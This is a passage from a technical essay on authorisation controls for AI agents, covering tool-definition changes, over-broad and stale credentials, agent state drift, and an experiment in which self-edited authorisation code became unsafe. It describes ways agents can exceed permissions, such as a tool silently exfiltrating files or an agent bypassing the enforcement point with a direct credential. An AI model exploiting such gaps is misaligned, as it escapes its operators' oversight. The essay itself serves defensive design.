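deny(C)    :- call(C,T), sends_mail(T), not approved(C).
```

The condition `vetted(T)` is necessary because the deny rule has no effect until somebody records `sends_mail(forward_thread)`. The operator must also keep `vetted` closed, or the server could mark its own tools as vetted.

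The Model Context Protocol lets servers announce new tools. A client, the program that connects the agent to a server, fetches the server's tool names and schemas with a `tools/list` request. To learn of later changes, it has to open a notification stream and ask for tool-list notices, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send, leaving out any it doesn't support. Under the caching rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a notice immediately makes the client's stored list stale, so the client has to fetch the list again before relying on it.

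A client can miss a change because it never subscribed to notices or because the server doesn't offer them. If a connection to a local server drops, the client has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. Each list also has a lifetime, which is five minutes in one of the Model Context Protocol's examples. But the lifetime is only an estimate, and the protocol allows a server to change the list sooner. Some clients may also ignore notices. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complain that the client doesn't act on them during a session.

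These rules help keep the client's list current, but a current list can still contain tools that nobody has reviewed. To catch those, the enforcement point should compare each tool's definition with its approved version and block calls to any tool whose definition is new or different. Even this check wouldn't detect the change to `summarize`, because its entry in the new list would be the same.

Zhou and Zhang suggest describing each tool with an effect contract, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. The enforcement point could then compare a call's possible effects with the policy. The check may block legitimate work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and may miss a violation if the contract omits effects it can. For services whose code outsiders can't inspect, they suggest trial runs in a sandbox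 and monitoring of outgoing data. Both can reveal new behaviour, but a trial run may not trigger it.

### When a credential allows more than the policy

An operator may write the right policy but lose part of it when issuing credentials. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system issues a credential that only grants permission to send mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the credential is genuine, then accepts a message to Bob because it never received the policy's restrictions.

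Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the system should meet:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example by turning a request to the mail service into "this summary goes to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy itself allows. If order or totals matter, both sets contain sequences of effects.

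In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "the summary goes to Alice". The left side also contains "the summary goes to Bob" and every other message the credential allows, so the condition fails. A credential that allows less than the policy blocks some legitimate work but causes no unauthorised effect.

This containment test works like the one for policy edits, but it checks the running controls instead of the new policy. An operator needs both tests. If an edit removes Carol from the list of approved recipients, a solver can prove that the edit only narrows the policy. But the agent can still email Carol if it can reach the mail service directly with its general credential.

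According to Zhou and Zhang, software can check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of effects must use a decidable language, such as Datalog or conditions over finite sets of values. The translation α must include every resource a call might affect. Nothing may bypass the controls. The second requirement is easy to get wrong. For example, if α treats a mailing list as one recipient and Bob subscribes to that list, the test can pass even though Bob receives the summary.

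One way to prevent the loss is to put the recipient and content limits into the credential, if the service can enforce them. Another is to keep the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it. The operator then has to trust the custodian and keep it running.

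### Permissions issued under an old version

Credentials and approvals can remain usable after the policy that allowed them has changed. Suppose a policy allows transfers of up to 500. On Monday, a manager approves a transfer of 300, and the system issues a credential for it that is valid for a week. On Wednesday, an edit lowers the limit to 100, and the solver confirms that the edit only removes permissions. On Friday, the agent presents the credential to the payment service, which accepts it and pays 300.

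The proof is correct because it shows only that A(new) ⊆ A(old). The transfer of 300 is in A(old) but not in A(new), and the proof does not cancel any credential for it. Every old authorisation would remain justified only if A(old) ⊆ A(new), so any narrowing that removes calls is a reason to look for outstanding credentials. In a logic program, removing a fact immediately removes the conclusions that depend on it, but a credential held elsewhere keeps working until it expires or the service stops accepting it.

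Saved approvals can also change what an agent is allowed to do without any edit to the policy text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) that several production coding agents keep these approvals across tasks and sessions.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol binds a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, so clients may not reuse them with another server and must register again if the server changes (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). This prevents one kind of misuse, but the issuer usually stays the same when an operator edits the policy, so the rule doesn't cancel the transfer of 300.

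In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter scheme, EBL-Core, in which each authorisation covers one exact action with all its details filled in. The authorisation records the policy versions, evidence and circumstances behind the decision, along with a period of validity. When the agent tries to use it, the system checks that the action, evidence and circumstances match those in the authorisation, that the recorded policy versions exactly match the current ones, and that the policies still allow the action. If any check fails, the authorisation is void and the system must make a new decision.

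Wu and colleagues explicitly apply this rule to edits that narrow a policy, so an earlier authorisation becomes void even if the new policy is proven to allow no more than the old one. This is simple to enforce, but it voids authorisations for actions that the edit didn't affect. For example, changing a calendar rule would void the authorisation for every pending payment covered by the same policy.

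An alternative that requires fewer new approvals is to check each pending action against the new policy and keep the authorisation if the action is still allowed. That would stop the transfer of 300 and leave a transfer of 50 in place. But the manager may have approved the 50 because the old policy also required a second signature. If a later edit removes that requirement, the transfer is still allowed, although the reason for approving it has gone. Requiring the exact policy version sends such cases back for a decision.

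EBL-Core authorisations also work only once. As with a shared quota, the check and the use have to happen in a single step. Here that step must also include the effect itself, so that no revocation can come in between. Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorisation, exactly one succeeded. Another 100 trials, in which a revocation competed with an attempted use, all ended in a valid state. The implementation ran in memory, so these results don't show how the scheme would perform across separate services. Wu and colleagues also leave it to whoever deploys the scheme to ensure that no payment can bypass the check.

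Revocation has limits that no version rule can remove. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access to a data source stops future reads but doesn't control the copies an agent already has. Cancelling a submitted request needs the cooperation of the service handling it, and nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. After a timeout, revoking permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded.

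### When the agent is no longer the one the user authorised

Even if the policy, tools and credentials stay the same, the agent using them may change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that a user authorises to diagnose a failed test. The agent later stores untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next phase to a sub-agent that releases software. If the session keeps its permissions, they now belong to an agent rather different from the one the user authorised.

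An agent's task can change while its model, memory and tools stay the same. For example, an agent may move from editing and testing code to pushing it to a shared repository, which affects other people's work. A system that checks only whether the tools have changed would not detect this change.

Zhang and Zhang propose state-bound authority, in which an authorisation depends on the state of the agent and its task. When the user grants it, the system fixes three things:

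- The effect ceiling B is the largest set of effects that the agent may ever have under this authorisation.
- The initial authority P₀ is the part of B that is active at the start.
- The transition envelope is a list of the kinds of change that the authorisation can withstand.

Suppose B contains reading the repository, editing it and pushing to one branch, while P₀ contains only reading and editing. The envelope permits new memories and local tools, but no change of model provider. If the tests pass, the system may activate the permission to push, provided the user accepted test results as sufficient evidence. It can't activate permission to deploy, because deployment isn't in B. For any proposed set of permissions, the system computes

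```
P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B
```

If the operator switches to another model provider, the system suspends the authorisation, even though the new model would have the same permissions. The suspension comes from the envelope, which determines whether this agent may still act within the ceiling on its permissions. Only the user can raise that ceiling, by issuing a new authorisation.

The security proof is a chain of containments. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor attributes to an action a, and Eff(S,a) the effects that a really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state S. For every action that the monitor allows,

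```
Eff(S,a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B
```

The monitor enforces the second containment by checking the action and the third by computing the intersection. The first containment is an assumption, which fails if `summarize` starts sending files to an outside service while the monitor still treats it as a local tool. The proof also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't modify the monitor, and that each sub-agent's authority lies within a ceiling issued by a user.

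An agent may produce the evidence that activates its own permissions, for example by running the tests it must pass before it can push. Zhang and Zhang accept this for permissions below the ceiling. But an agent under an attacker's influence may also be able to produce that evidence, so the security guarantee is still only B. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

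The fixed ceiling resembles the reference policy that limits a series of policy edits, and it is just as hard to set, since a high ceiling permits more damage and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured either effect, or how often a reasonable ceiling would suspend an agent after a harmless change.

### An experiment with self-improving agents

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's code is improved under one set of authorisation rules and the rules then change. A language model repeatedly edits the program that performs protected actions, trying to make it more efficient without breaking any rule. The initial program asks the authorisation service for permission before every action, which adds 12 units of overhead each time, while checking only whether a token's version number has changed adds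 1. A common improvement is therefore to remember the earlier permission and ask again only when the number changes.

Checking the token's version number works as long as permission depends only on the token. After four rounds of editing, the researchers made permission depend on something else as well. In half of the runs, this was an upstream authorisation, which somebody could revoke without changing the token's version number. In the other half, it was how the service classified the resource. The version query still returned the same kind of answer, but that answer was no longer enough to show that the agent had permission.

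The experiment used three editing models, two kinds of new dependency and 12 random seeds, which makes 72 blocks. In each block, several strategies continued from the same starting point for six more rounds. Four of them kept an archive of earlier programs and differed in which test results they used. One choice concerned the program that the model would edit next, and the other concerned the program that would run:

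| Results used to choose what to edit | Results used to choose what runs | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Historical | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Current | Historical | 22 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| Historical | Current | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Current | Current | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

A program counted as unsafe if it caused at least one unauthorised effect. A fully correct program had to cause none and complete all the permitted work, so a program couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

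Rechecking the program that would run eliminated the unsafe endpoints, but rechecking only the program to be edited made no difference. The paired strategies had identical candidates at the first selection after the change, so the difference didn't come from one strategy having better repairs to choose from. In 123 of the 132 cases where historical results led to an unsafe choice, a new candidate that passed the current tests was available.

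All 22 unsafe programs came from one editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 24 of the 72 starting points. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The rate of 22 in 72 is therefore weak evidence of how often self-improving agents in general become unsafe. The comparison between historical and current results is still convincing because the strategies shared the same starting points.

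The zero also depends on the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried the programs on combinations of events that the selection process had never included. Of the 72 programs chosen with current results for deployment alone, 2 were unsafe. When current results were used for both choices, none was unsafe, but one was not fully correct. The programs had passed a test suite but had not been proved correct, so the tests could have missed errors.

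The historical results are like a policy proof that an operator keeps after its assumptions have changed. The proof may still be valid for the old conditions, but the operator needs to know whether it applies to the system running now.

A failed recheck must also affect which program runs. In a separate test with unchanged rules, Zhang and colleagues had two editing models try to repair each of 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current program when nothing passed left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while falling back to the initial program restored safety each time.

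When the rules change, the fallback must be checked again too. Of the 72 programs that had most recently passed the full set of old tests, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 had other errors. If no program passes, the agent has to pause.

### Four remedies and their limits

**Pinned tool definitions.** The operator stores a fingerprint of each tool's reviewed definition, and the enforcement point refuses calls if the current definition doesn't match. ETDI, another proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, uses versioned definitions that the provider signs and that declare the permissions each tool needs. With pinning, a changed schema or description gets reviewed before the agent uses it, but harmless updates also stop the tool until somebody approves them. There are many tools to review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues,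 2026) cites a count of 177,436 created for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026.

Pinning a tool's definition doesn't stop the code behind it from changing. If the tool runs locally, the operator can also pin the code and restrict the addresses it may contact, which would have stopped `summarize` from sending files elsewhere. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can only monitor its behaviour or rely on the provider.

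**Short-lived credentials.** If credentials expire after ten minutes, one issued under an old policy can remain usable for at most ten minutes after an edit. This limit holds only if the issuer checks the current policy at each renewal. Short lifetimes mean more requests to the issuer, and agents may have to stop when it is unavailable. They also don't correct a credential that is too broad. An agent with permission to send mail to anyone can still email the wrong person within ten minutes.

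**Triggers for re-verification.** An operator can decide in advance which changes require a new check. The following list builds on six kinds of change that Zhang and Zhang describe, with policy edits and credentials added:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Policy edit | Unused credentials and saved approvals from earlier versions |
| New or changed tool | The tool's effects against all permit and deny rules |
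| New way of issuing credentials | Whether the credentials allow anything the policy refuses |
| New model, instructions or lasting memory | Whether the user's authorisation permits this kind of change |
| New sub-agent | Whether its authority lies within its parent's |
| New phase, such as deployment after testing | Whether the authorisation covers the new effects |
| Change to the sandbox, approval process or monitor | Whether every effect still passes through a working check |

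The system should suspend the affected permissions until the check succeeds. Triggers that are too sensitive would make the agent unusable. Zhang and Zhang note that tying an authorisation to the agent's exact state would detect every change but reject many harmless ones, since even a new memory alters the state. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, choosing which tests to run from current results required 23.1% more tests than choosing them from historical results. The main weakness of triggers is that they depend on somebody noticing the change. For example, a remote tool can start forwarding data without producing any event the operator's system can detect.

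Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start, so that the decision uses the current policy and facts. In the experiment, the initial program worked this way and remained fully correct in all 72 blocks after the rules changed. However, programs chosen with current test results cost 36.4% less to run on average than it did, not counting the cost of testing them. The extra cost is probably worth paying for rare or irreversible actions, such as payments.

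A check at each call can still use a wrong description of the tool. Something may also change between the check and the action unless the two happen as a single step, as EBL-Core requires. The check can't stop an action that bypasses it. If the agent holds a credential that the mail service accepts directly, it may be able to send the message to Bob without going through the enforcement point, even if that point checks every call it receives.
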